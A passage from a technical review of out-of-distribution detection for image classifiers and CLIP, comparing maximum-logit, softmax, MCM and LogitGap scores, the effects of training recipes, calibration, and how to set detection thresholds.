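If r_ID is larger than r_OOD, this condition is stricter than s_ID ≥ s_OOD, so fewer pairs stay in the correct order. For example, an ID image might start with a maximum logit of 10 and an OOD image with 8. If the ID logit shrinks by 40% and the OOD logit by 20%, they end at 6 and 6.4, and the OOD image ranks higher. If both shrank by 40%, they would end at 6 and 4.8, and the ID image would still rank higher.

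On ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup reduced the maximum logit by a larger proportion for ID images than for OOD images, as the second proposition requires, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed it. The propositions don't explain why ID logits shrink more. One likely reason is that limiting the gap between logits most affects confidently recognised images, and most of those are ID.

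The TinyImageNet results above seem to contradict this, because label smoothing raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 78.4% to 83.0%. Vaze and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing by its effect on accuracy. The best value was 0.9 for TinyImageNet, far above the usual 0.1, and zero for the other standard datasets. Their network was also smaller and had only 20 known classes. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting result. There is good evidence that label smoothing does harm in networks trained on hundreds of ImageNet classes, but this may not extend to every classifier.

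### Retraining only the last layer

If most of the damage is in the logits, replacing the layer that computes them should repair much of it. Xiong and colleagues call their version of this repair AugDelete:

1. Run the training images through the network once and store their feature vectors.
2. Retrain the last linear layer on those vectors with ordinary labels, without label smoothing or mixup.
3. Leave all the other weights unchanged.

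The table gives AUROC for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | First weights | Second weights | Second weights with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| KNN | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

AugDelete fully restored the maximum logit's AUROC and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, to 80.3%. The maximum logit's FPR95 improved from 84.8% to 63.1% but remained 10 points worse than with the first weights. KNN didn't change because it uses only the features. NNGuide, which uses both logits and features, recovered about half its loss, which suggests that the newer recipe also somewhat harmed the features. On ImageNet-200, AugDelete also raised AUROC, from 82.8% to 85.6%, still short of the old recipe's 87.0%.

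Retraining the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the whole network. Using 10% of the training images already brought a significant improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 20% to 30%. But AugDelete changes some weights and needs labelled training images, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc detector, and someone who has only the finished classifier can't use it.

The comparison of the two sets of weights leaves out MSP, so it shows how far the maximum logit's performance can fall but not whether MSP would have done better on the same network.

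### Changing the loss from the start

Mixup does less harm when it supplements ordinary training instead of replacing it. RegMixup adds the loss on blended images to the usual loss on unblended ones, so training still encourages large logits on unblended images. On ImageNet-200, it raised accuracy to 87.6% and left the maximum logit's AUROC at 87.0%, the same as under the old recipe.

Xiong and colleagues go further with AugRevise. They noticed that blended images get maximum logits similar to those of OOD images, so they use the blends as substitutes for OOD data. An extra loss term pushes the logits of unblended images above those of the blends, and AugDelete then retrains the last layer. After this training, the choice between the maximum logit and MSP made almost no difference to AUROC on the two ImageNet datasets. The maximum logit reached 84.77% and MSP 84.78% on ImageNet-1K, and the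 two were within 0.01 points of each other on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit led by 1.2 points.

LogitNorm is an older training method that limits overconfidence in a different way. It divides each image's logits by the Euclidean length of the logit vector, ‖z‖, before computing the loss:

L = −log softmax(z / (τ‖z‖))_y

Here y is the correct class and τ is a fixed constant. Logits of (6, 3, 1) and (12, 6, 2) give the same loss, so the network can't lower the loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, only by changing their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another.

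Xiong and colleagues list results for LogitNorm with MSP as the score. The other two columns are for models with ordinary training. All values are AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data, and the MSP averages use the OpenOOD v1.5 results given earlier.

| ID dataset | Ordinary training, MSP | Ordinary training, maximum logit | LogitNorm, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
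| ImageNet-200 | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | 80.6% | 83.0% | 83.1% |

LogitNorm improves MSP by 1.0 to 2.5 points on all three datasets. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, the maximum logit of an ordinary classifier does about as well without retraining. LogitNorm has a clearer advantage in FPR95, which was 40.3% on ImageNet-200, compared with 46.9% for the maximum logit after ordinary training.

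### Fifty-six recipes for one network

In the broadest test of training recipes, *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Their eight OOD datasets include the usual near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, images of digits and clothing, and synthetic images. Keeping the architecture and training photographs fixed removes two factors that Vaze and colleagues had varied along with accuracy.

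Averaged over all the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2% and then tended to fall. Below 76.2%, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Adversarially trained networks account for most of that range. They learn from images altered to mislead them, which makes them more robust but less accurate. At or above 76.2%, the correlation was only −0.08, so accuracy is a poor predictor of detection there.

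Four networks with almost the same accuracy illustrate how much the recipe matters:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC over 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| A3, a recipe from the timm model library | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.4% | 79.0% |

AugMix combines several altered versions of the same photograph, so the label stays the same. Training with it gave higher accuracy than the original recipe and slightly better detection (89.7% against 89.1%). Supervised contrastive learning first trains the features to group images by class, then adds a classifier. RegMixup had a mean AUROC of 88.1%, 4 points above mixup, which agrees with the ImageNet-200 results.

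The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* follows the maximum logit through four of the recipes, with iNaturalist as the OOD data.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error | FPR95, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 3.6% | 30.6% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% | 57.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 70.9% |
| Torchvision's second recipe | 80.9% | 41.3% | 77.5% |

Accuracy increases with every row while the maximum logit gets worse at detecting OOD inputs. The maximum logit normally does well on far-OOD datasets such as iNaturalist, so a bad recipe can remove the score's main strength. ReAct, normally the better detector on such data, worsened even more, with its FPR95 rising from 16.8% with the original recipe to 88.6% with torchvision's second recipe.

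These recipes also changed the features. The average feature norm was 2.9 times as large under the original recipe as under torchvision's second recipe, and the second recipe produced roughly a hundred times as many activations close to zero. A new last layer can't undo these changes, which may explain why AugDelete's repair was incomplete.

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with an average rank of 5.15, followed by GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, at 6.54. MSP and calibrated temperature were among the lower-ranked scores. Results for individual scores appear mostly in plots, and the discussion doesn't give the maximum logit's rank separately.

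MSP improved steeply as accuracy rose towards the original level. Above that level, SCALE and ReAct lost much of their performance, while Hendrycks and colleagues' method of comparing softmax probabilities with class templates didn't decline. The combination of recipe and detector accounts for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone, so a detector's average rank is a weak guide to how it will do on a particular network.

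MSP's overall AUROC depends on accuracy partly because it is an average of two AUROCs, one for correctly classified ID images and one for misclassified ones, weighted by the network's accuracy. In typical results over the 56 networks, these were 90.7% and 67.7%. If both stayed the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would raise the overall AUROC only from 85.2% to 86.3%. Larger changes in either direction must come from how training alters the scores.

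### Calibrating an underconfident classifier

The original ResNet-50 recipe produces an overconfident network, as ordinary training usually does, so the calibrated temperature is above 1. Torchvision's second recipe produces an underconfident network, with a reported calibration error of 41.3%. Overconfidence can account for at most 19.1 points of that error, because the network misclassifies 19.1% of its test images and confidence can't exceed 100%. At least 22 points must therefore come from confidence that is too low. If the network were underconfident throughout, its average confidence would be about 40%, compared with an accuracy of 81%.

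The calibrated temperature for such a network should therefore be below 1. If the logits in the earlier two-class example differed by 0.5 instead of 3, the network would be only 62% confident but still right 80% of the time, and the calibrated temperature would be about 0.36. The calibration errors of the networks trained with mixup or CutMix alone are too small to prove underconfidence in this way, but these networks are probably underconfident because they were trained on blended labels.

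A temperature below 1 makes the softmax score rank inputs more by the gap between their top two logits, whereas ODIN's high temperatures make that gap matter less. Calibration slightly improved MSP with the original weights, but an underconfident network needs a temperature below 1 rather than above it, so calibrating it could lower AUROC.

This is an inference from the formula. Krumpl and colleagues tested calibrated temperature on all 56 networks, but they don't list the fitted temperatures, and the method's low average rank doesn't show whether it did better or worse than MSP on the underconfident networks. The size of any loss would also depend on how the recipe changed the logits. If label smoothing had halved every logit of an ordinary network, T = 0.5 would restore the original MSP ranking, but no single temperature can do so if training has shrunk the logits of ID images more than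 those of OOD images.

Good calibration isn't a sign of good detection either. Across all 56 networks and 21 detectors, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was −0.17, and adversarially trained networks accounted for most of it. The timm recipe D had a calibration error of 3.0%, lower than the original recipe's, but its mean AUROC was 83.5%, compared with 89.1% for the original.

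### Transformers and ResNets

Pretrained transformers often use newer training methods than ResNets, and some were trained on more data, so comparisons between the two usually involve differences in recipe as well as architecture. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the vision transformer departed from the trend linking accuracy and detection, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the classes the tests treated as unknown.

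Krumpl and colleagues avoided this overlap by using four ViT-B/16 transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K, each with a different recipe. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection on average. Detectors that reshape activations, such as SCALE, did much worse on them, while KNN and other scores based on feature distances or statistics held up better. Djurisic and colleagues likewise found that SCALE performed at about chance on a large vision transformer. With only four networks and four recipes, the test can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

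AugDelete offers some evidence that training is part of the cause. When Xiong and colleagues applied it to two torchvision transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, detection improved and accuracy stayed high. The method retrains the last layer without changing the transformer's design, so at least some of the original weakness came from how that layer was trained. Shijo and colleagues compared six pretrained networks that differ in both design and recipe, so their results also leave it unclear which of the two is responsible. A model's architecture alone is therefore not enough to tell which score will suit it.

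## Temperature and maximum similarity in CLIP models

CLIP, a vision-language model, can get the weight vectors of its last layer from the names of the classes, whereas an ordinary classifier learns them from labelled images. This difference changes what the maximum logit measures, and on some data it reverses the usual ranking of the two scores.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Pre-training on 400 million images with captions taught the encoders to give matching images and texts vectors that point in similar directions. To sort photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat", and encodes it as a text vector t_k. CLIP then compares the image vector v with each text vector:

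s_k = v · t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)

The similarity between an image and a class name is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1. The class with the highest similarity is the prediction. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images of the classes. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines an OOD image in this setting as one that belongs to none of the named classes, even if CLIP saw similar images in pre-training.

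CLIP computes its logits by dividing these similarities by 0.01, a factor that *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) describes as learned in pre-training. A similarity of 0.30 becomes a logit of 30. The factor is the same for every image, so the maximum logit ranks images in the same order as the largest similarity.

This score is only the largest cosine. It leaves out the feature norm, the weight norms and the constants b_k of an ordinary last layer, so an image cannot score higher just by activating the network strongly. In Zhang and Xiang's tests on CIFAR-100, the largest cosine did slightly better than the full maximum logit.

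CLIP also lacks the mechanism that keeps an ordinary classifier's mean logit fairly constant. That mechanism depends on training the last layer's weights directly with softmax, but CLIP's text vectors come from an encoder, so an image can be somewhat similar to every class name at once.

### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues proposed Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the highest softmax probability computed from the similarities:

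S_MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k / T) / [exp(s_1 / T) + … + exp(s_K / T)]

MCM applies a softmax to similarities, with T = 1 by default. CLIP's own logits are these similarities multiplied by 100, so MCM's default is equivalent to a high-temperature softmax score on those logits, with T = 100. MSP on CLIP's logits, which uses T = 1, is equivalent to MCM with T = 0.01.

The difference matters because similarities to different class names are often only a few hundredths apart. The invented similarities below are for cat, dog and truck, in that order.

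| Image | Similarities | Largest similarity | MCM, T = 0.01 | MCM, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat that resembles a dog (ID) | 0.30, 0.29, 0.18 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 34.76% |
| Airplane (OOD) | 0.26, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.26 | 93.6% | 34.12% |
| Patterned fabric (OOD) | 0.31, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.31 | 78.7% | 33.78% |

At T = 0.01, the cat scores lowest because its similarity to "dog" is only 0.01 below its largest similarity. At T = 1, all the scores are close to one third, but their order depends on how far the other similarities fall below the largest on average, and the cat ranks first. The largest similarity by itself ranks the fabric first, even though the fabric matches all three names about equally well.

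Once T is high enough, raising it further makes little difference. With ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, Ming and colleagues found that MCM at T = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with the largest similarity, and T = 10 performed about as well. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared MCM with its high-temperature limit, the largest similarity minus the mean. Their FPR95 differed by less than 0.2 points on all the paper's core benchmarks.

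*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) varied the temperature from 0.001 to 2.0 and found that it had little effect within a certain range. But that test used a score that also compares images with descriptions of OOD classes, so it doesn't show that plain MCM is equally insensitive.

Very low temperatures are risky because they make the score depend on the gap between the top two classes. Liang, Hou and colleagues, who proposed LogitGap, tested a related score, the difference between the two highest probabilities, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. Its average AUROC on three difficult OOD datasets was 67.9%, compared with 77.2% for MCM.

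### Where MCM beats the largest similarity

Ming and colleagues tested both scores on CLIP-B/16, which uses a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The table averages results over iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene datasets SUN and Places. ID is the positive class for FPR95 in all the CLIP results.

| ID dataset | Largest similarity, FPR95 | MCM, FPR95 | Largest similarity, AUROC | MCM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
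| Stanford-Cars | 0.07% | 0.08% | 99.98% | 99.89% |
| Oxford-Pet | 0.14% | 1.70% | 99.95% | 99.62% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 1.86% | 99.28% | 99.43% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 0.33% | 99.46% | 99.78% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 2.60% | 97.71% | 99.32% |
| ImageNet-1K | 69.08% | 42.74% | 83.59% | 90.77% |

MCM has a lower FPR95 than the largest similarity, by 26 points on ImageNet-1K and 11 points on ImageNet-20. On the car and pet datasets, the largest similarity does as well or better. Ming and colleagues attribute the large gains to harder tasks with more classes, but the gain is also large on ImageNet-20, which has only 20 classes.

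Liang, Hou and colleagues state that MCM generally separates ID and OOD images better than the maximum logit. Their own CLIP-B/16 results support this only for some of the tests:

| ID dataset | OOD data | Maximum logit, FPR95 | MCM, FPR95 | Maximum logit, AUROC | MCM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Far-OOD | 64.86% | 43.67% | 83.75% | 90.74% |
| ImageNet-1K | Difficult | 77.47% | 78.83% | 76.96% | 77.15% |
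| ImageNet-100 | Difficult | 46.68% | 49.94% | 90.10% | 90.35% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 8.40% | 6.40% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 20.20% | 22.60% | 97.25% | 97.17% |

The far-OOD group comes from OpenOOD v1.5. The difficult group consists of NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. MCM does much better than the maximum logit on the far-OOD group, but the two scores nearly tie on the difficult group. They also nearly tie on the difficult group for four other CLIP image encoders tested with ImageNet-1K as ID. Across all five encoders, MCM's AUROC on this group is 0.2 to 0.9 points higher, but the maximum logit has the lower FPR95 with four of them.

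With ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the maximum logit has its largest advantage over MSP on far-OOD data, but with CLIP, this is the kind of data on which it falls furthest behind MCM.

Liang, Hou and colleagues also report a small lead for MSP over the maximum logit on an ordinary ResNet-50, with average AUROCs of 84.6% and 84.3% over five OOD datasets. Their maximum logit results match OpenOOD v1.5 exactly, but their MSP results are 1.6 points higher than OpenOOD's on near-OOD data and 4.1 points higher on far-OOD data. They don't explain this difference, which a higher temperature could have caused, so the lead is weak evidence that the reversal extends beyond CLIP.

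### What softmax adds for CLIP

The mean similarity helps explain MCM's large lead on far-OOD data. Liang, Hou and colleagues measured CLIP-B/16's logits with the 1,000 ImageNet class names:

| Images | Largest logit | Mean of the other logits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 30.8 | 17.3 | 13.5 |
| iNaturalist | 26.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| SUN | 26.7 | 17.9 | 8.8 |
| Textures | 28.7 | 18.9 | 9.8 |

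Texture images match the typical class name better than ImageNet photographs do, which raises their largest logit. The average largest logit differs by only 2.1 between ImageNet and Textures, but the difference grows to 3.7 after subtracting the mean of the other logits. These averages don't show how much the scores overlap, but they fit the detection results, where the maximum logit accepted 86% of texture images and MCM accepted 59%.

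Ming and colleagues offer a related explanation. An OOD image has similar cosines with all the class names, while an ID image has one that is clearly higher than the rest. They argue that applying softmax helps with CLIP because its similarities are close together, but makes an ordinary classifier overconfident because softmax training has already pushed the correct logit far above the others.

Their experiment with a trained last layer fits this account. They kept CLIP-B's image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features with ImageNet-1K labels. The energy score, which is usually close to the maximum logit, had an average FPR95 of 35.9%, compared with 59.9% for MSP. The usual ranking returned when an ordinary last layer replaced the text vectors. But the comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect, because MSP also uses a much lower temperature than MCM relative to the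 logits.

Ming and colleagues also prove that MCM has a false positive rate no higher than the largest similarity's under certain conditions. They assume that for every OOD image, the second-highest similarity exceeds the average of the similarities below the top one by less than some δ. The temperature must then satisfy

T > λ(K − 1)(λ_wo + δ − s_2) / (Kλ − 1)

where λ is the threshold for MCM, λ_wo is the threshold for the largest similarity, and s_2 is the second-highest similarity. For ImageNet-100, they estimate λ = 0.011, λ_wo = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and s_2 = 0.23, which gives T > 0.65, so T = 1 passes. However, this check is sensitive to rounding because λ is so close to 1/K. If λ were 0.0105 instead, the bound would be about 1.25 and T = 1 would fail. The measured gain of 22.6 points is better evidence for using softmax here.

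### LogitGap and its theorem

Basic LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and all the others, ranks images in the same order as MCM does at high temperatures. The practical version uses only the N largest logits. To choose N without real OOD images, Liang, Hou and colleagues take 100 ID images, blend the feature vectors of images from different classes and usually add noise. They pick the N for which the mean of the second to Nth logits is highest for these artificial images relative to the ID images. This gave N = 88 for ImageNet-1K. Keeping the top 20% of the logits worked almost as well.

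On the difficult group for ImageNet-1K, LogitGap with the chosen N lowered average FPR95 from MCM's 78.8% to 74.9% and raised AUROC from 77.2% to 79.4%. On the far-OOD group, it lowered FPR95 from 43.7% to 41.1% and raised AUROC by only 0.3 points.

The gain comes from leaving out the lower logits. When LogitGap used nearly all 1,000 logits, its FPR95 almost exactly matched MCM's:

| OOD dataset | MCM | LogitGap, nearly all logits | LogitGap, N = 88 |
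|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 79.67% | 79.65% | 77.42% |
| ImageNet-O | 75.85% | 75.90% | 71.95% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 80.98% | 81.04% | 75.40% |

Liang, Hou and colleagues argue that restricting the score to the top logits isn't enough on its own, based on a test with CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text. With 25 known and 25 unknown sound classes, FPR95 was 26.4% for MCM, 27.9% for MCM restricted to the top five logits, and 17.5% for LogitGap with the same five. At a high temperature, though, restricted MCM would rank the sounds in the same order as LogitGap. The difference in FPR95 suggests that the temperature in this test was too low for the rankings to match, so a higher one might have closed the gap.

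Their theorem makes the stronger claim that basic LogitGap's false positive rate is at most MCM's whenever T > 2(K − 1). With 1,000 classes, this condition requires T to be above 1,998, while MCM's default is 1.

The proof requires more than the theorem states. It treats two cases separately, but both need

λ_gap ≥ 2(K − 1) λ_MCM

where λ_gap and λ_MCM are the two thresholds. MCM is never below 1/K, so λ_MCM must be at least 1/K unless MCM accepts every image. The condition then requires λ_gap to be at least 2(K − 1)/K. The proof averages the gaps over all K classes, including the zero gap of the predicted class, and 2(K − 1)/K is the largest average possible for similarities between −1 and 1. LogitGap would therefore have to reject every image.

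The proof thus covers only cases where MCM accepts everything or LogitGap rejects everything, and neither happens at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The experiments support using the top N logits, but the theorem doesn't explain their results.

### Zero-shot CLIP and a supervised transformer

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, using MSP and the maximum logit as scores. Both models had a ViT-Base image encoder. For CLIP, they followed a common practice and averaged the text vectors of several sentences per class.

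CLIP was substantially better on far-OOD data but had no clear advantage on near-OOD data. The far-OOD result also held when Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted or restyled images of known classes as ID. They warn against a firm conclusion because most detectors don't work with zero-shot CLIP and MCM has the same simple form as MSP.

They also tested DINOv2, which learns image features without labels, by training a linear classifier on top of it. DINOv2 beat the supervised transformer on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, so large-scale pre-training can improve detection without CLIP's text vectors.

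Model size and prompt wording also affect MCM's performance. With ImageNet-1K as ID, Ming and colleagues found that replacing CLIP-B with the larger CLIP-L lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.7% to 38.2%. Averaging the text vectors of five sentences per class lowered it further, to 35.2%, without adding computation per image.

### Different ID datasets, different winners

Most tests of CLIP detectors use ImageNet as the ID dataset. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets and found that the ranking often reverses. MCM does better than the maximum logit on ImageNet-1K but worse on pets, food, handwritten digits and CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. On CUB-200, FPR95 was 2% for the maximum logit and 23% for MCM.

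They explain this using level, which is the largest similarity, and sharpness, which is the largest similarity minus the mean. MCM measures only sharpness, so it ignores how well the image matches the class names overall. A photograph of a sparrow probably matches all 200 bird names fairly well, so the best match stands out less. A photograph of a car matches none of them, so level easily separates the two. ImageNet's class names are more varied, so the right name stands out more clearly for an ID photograph.

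Sharpness can also fail when the ID images don't look like ordinary photographs. On satellite images and line drawings, even ID images didn't match any one class name much better than the others, and MCM performed close to chance.

When De la Jara and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet classes, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM. Adding class names can therefore change which score works best on the same images. In 7 of 13 tests, replacing CLIP with another vision-language model also changed which of five detectors performed best.

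Every detector tested had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. To reduce this risk, De la Jara and colleagues convert a detector's score, a level score and a sharpness score into percentiles among unlabelled ID images and keep the lowest of the three. An image at the 60th percentile for MCM, the 50th for sharpness and the 2nd for level gets a final score of 2%, so high scores on some measures can't offset a low score on another. The level and sharpness scores also use similarities from separate patches of the image. This method reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%.

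## Setting a threshold and using the scores in practice

A score only ranks inputs. To act on it, a system needs a threshold τ, and choosing one takes no OOD data:

1. Set aside ID images that played no part in training and that resemble those the classifier will receive.
2. Run them through the finished classifier and record their scores.
3. Decide what share of ID images to accept, such as 95%.
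4. Set τ so that this share of the recorded scores is at or above it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after any change to the network's weights, the temperature, the image preprocessing or the numerical precision.

With 1,000 held-out ID images and a target of accepting 95% of them, τ is the 51st-lowest score. Training images are a poor substitute because the network was fitted to them and tends to give them higher scores than new images. A threshold set on them would reject more than 5% of new ID images.

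The size of the held-out set limits how close the real share comes to 95%. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 images and 2.2 points with 100.

This procedure controls how many ID images the system rejects, but it doesn't measure how many OOD images the system accepts. Estimating that number requires a sample of OOD images.

### Moving a threshold to another network

Logits have no fixed scale, so a maximum-logit threshold chosen for one network may not work for another. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph logits of 6, 3 and 1, and its threshold is 5. A second network whose logits are all half as large would rank every image in the same order, but its maximum logit for this photograph would be 3, so the same threshold would reject it. Real networks differ by more than this. The maximum logit averaged 9.0 on ID images for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 described earlier,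 but 26.5 even on OOD plant photographs for CLIP, so a threshold of 8 carried over to CLIP would accept almost everything.

The share of ID images with softmax scores above a threshold such as 0.8 depends on the network and the temperature. The threshold therefore needs the same check when either changes, even though softmax scores always lie between 1/K and 1.

A softmax probability isn't the probability that an image is in-distribution, because it only compares the known classes with one another. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a network that identifies instruments in surgical video. The network's average confidence was 79% on in-distribution images that it labelled as graspers, but 94% on out-of-distribution images of robotic instruments that it gave the same label. It seems to use this label for instruments that clearly fit no other class.

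Numerical precision can also change softmax scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit leads the others by about 17, so all such images get the same score. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that this affected 82% of CIFAR-10 test images with a vision transformer. MSP's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic, 85.9% in 32-bit and 69.3% in 16-bit. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or applying a temperature before softmax. The maximum logit avoids this problem because it skips softmax. Rounding to 1 can lower AUROC, but it doesn't change which images pass a threshold below 1.

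### How many alarms are real

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. This FPR95 of 60% is close to the average that Li and colleagues report for logit-based scores on ImageNet-1K.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,465 | 535 | 10,000 |

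Only 40 of the detector's 535 alarms, about 7.5%, are real. That is still better than checking inputs at random, which would find one OOD input per hundred. The share of OOD inputs among those accepted falls from 1% to 0.63%.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, a is the share of ID inputs accepted and F is the share of OOD inputs accepted, then

share of alarms that are real = π(1 − F) / [π(1 − F) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

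Even if a better score let the detector catch all 100 OOD inputs, it would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be real. Accepting 99% of ID inputs would cut the false alarms to 99. If the detector then caught 20 OOD inputs, 17% of alarms would again be real, but it would miss the other 80. The right balance depends on how harmful a missed input is compared with a false alarm, and on π, which is often unknown. If 10% of inputs were OOD, 47% of alarms would be real with the original score and threshold.

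### One threshold per class

A single threshold can reject far more images from some classes than from others. Guarrera and colleagues measured this for the maximum logit by grouping ID images by predicted class. They then gave each group its own threshold, set to accept 95% of its images. The table shows the range across classes and the average share of OOD images accepted.

| ID dataset and network | ID accepted, one threshold | ID accepted, one per class | OOD accepted, one threshold | OOD accepted, one per class |
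|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 42% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57% | 65% |

Separate thresholds for each class are most useful when the mix of classes changes after deployment. Suppose a single threshold accepts 90% of cats and all trucks. If the two are equally common, it rejects 5% of ID images, as intended. If cats later make up 80% of the images, it rejects 8%. Guarrera and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit this by sending many images from a class that causes false alarms. With separate thresholds, the overall rate should stay near 5% whatever the mix, provided the network labels most images correctly.

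Using a separate threshold for each class increases the share of OOD images accepted most on ImageNet, by 8 percentage points. This is probably because a class whose own images get low logits also gets a low threshold, which lets through more of the OOD images assigned to it. With a single threshold, MSP accepted more OOD images than the maximum logit on all seven networks tested, and it accepted 64% of them on ImageNet.

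The narrow ranges in the table are probably too optimistic. CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 test images per class, so thresholds chosen on separate images would typically miss the 95% target by about 0.7 points. The reported standard deviation across classes is only 0.03 points, which suggests that the same images were used to set and check the thresholds.

Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly for rare classes. If a class has 20 held-out images, a single image determines its threshold. Even with 50 per class, as in ImageNet-1K's validation set, the standard error of a class's acceptance rate is about 3 points. The acceptance rates under a single threshold had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so sampling error could cancel much of the benefit. Standardized Max Logits, described earlier for road scenes, corrects for the same differences using each class's mean and standard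 deviation, which may be easier to estimate from few images.

### Corrupted and restyled images of known classes

A threshold set on clear photographs may reject a blurred photograph of a dog even though dog is a known class. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in a setting they call full-spectrum detection. They kept the OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K but added three kinds of image to the ID data: corrupted photographs, images in other styles, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. The table gives AUROC for MSP, GradNorm and SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each class.

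| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

MSP lost 15 points on near-OOD data and 13 on far-OOD data, more than either of the other scores. Most of the detectors tested lost over 10 points on near-OOD data. Training on more varied images helped a little. With AugMix, MSP reached 63.1% on near-OOD data and 74.6% on far-OOD data.

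The printed table of full-spectrum results leaves out the maximum logit, so it doesn't show which of the two scores degrades more. In Dietterich and Guyer's test with blurred objects, the maximum logit fell close to chance, which is indirect evidence that it has the same weakness.

A changed appearance doesn't always lower the score. Gutbrod and colleagues compared clear surgical frames with smoky frames from the same hospital. Both MSP and the maximum logit had an AUROC of 32% for telling them apart, so the smoky frames usually scored higher.

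Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with such images. Zhang and colleagues would accept them, because rejecting them wastes the classifier's ability to generalise. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that in medicine, flagging them can be more useful. Privacy rules limit medical training data, so a classifier may not generalise well to a different scanner. Jaeger and colleagues reject the question as too subjective, because nobody can say exactly how much blur makes an image an outlier. They would instead ask whether the classifier's label is wrong.

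The full-spectrum results look different by that last standard. The classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76% of the original, so some of the rejections that lowered AUROC would have prevented mistakes.

### Catching the classifier's own mistakes

The same decision can be scored differently in OOD detection and failure detection. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs labels a cat as a dog, accepting the prediction is correct in an OOD test because cats are in-distribution, but it is an error in a failure test because the label is wrong.

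Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on both kinds of problem in the FD-Shifts benchmark. Their main measure is AURC, the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. For the tests with new classes, they removed misclassified ID images and counted every OOD image as an error. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks.

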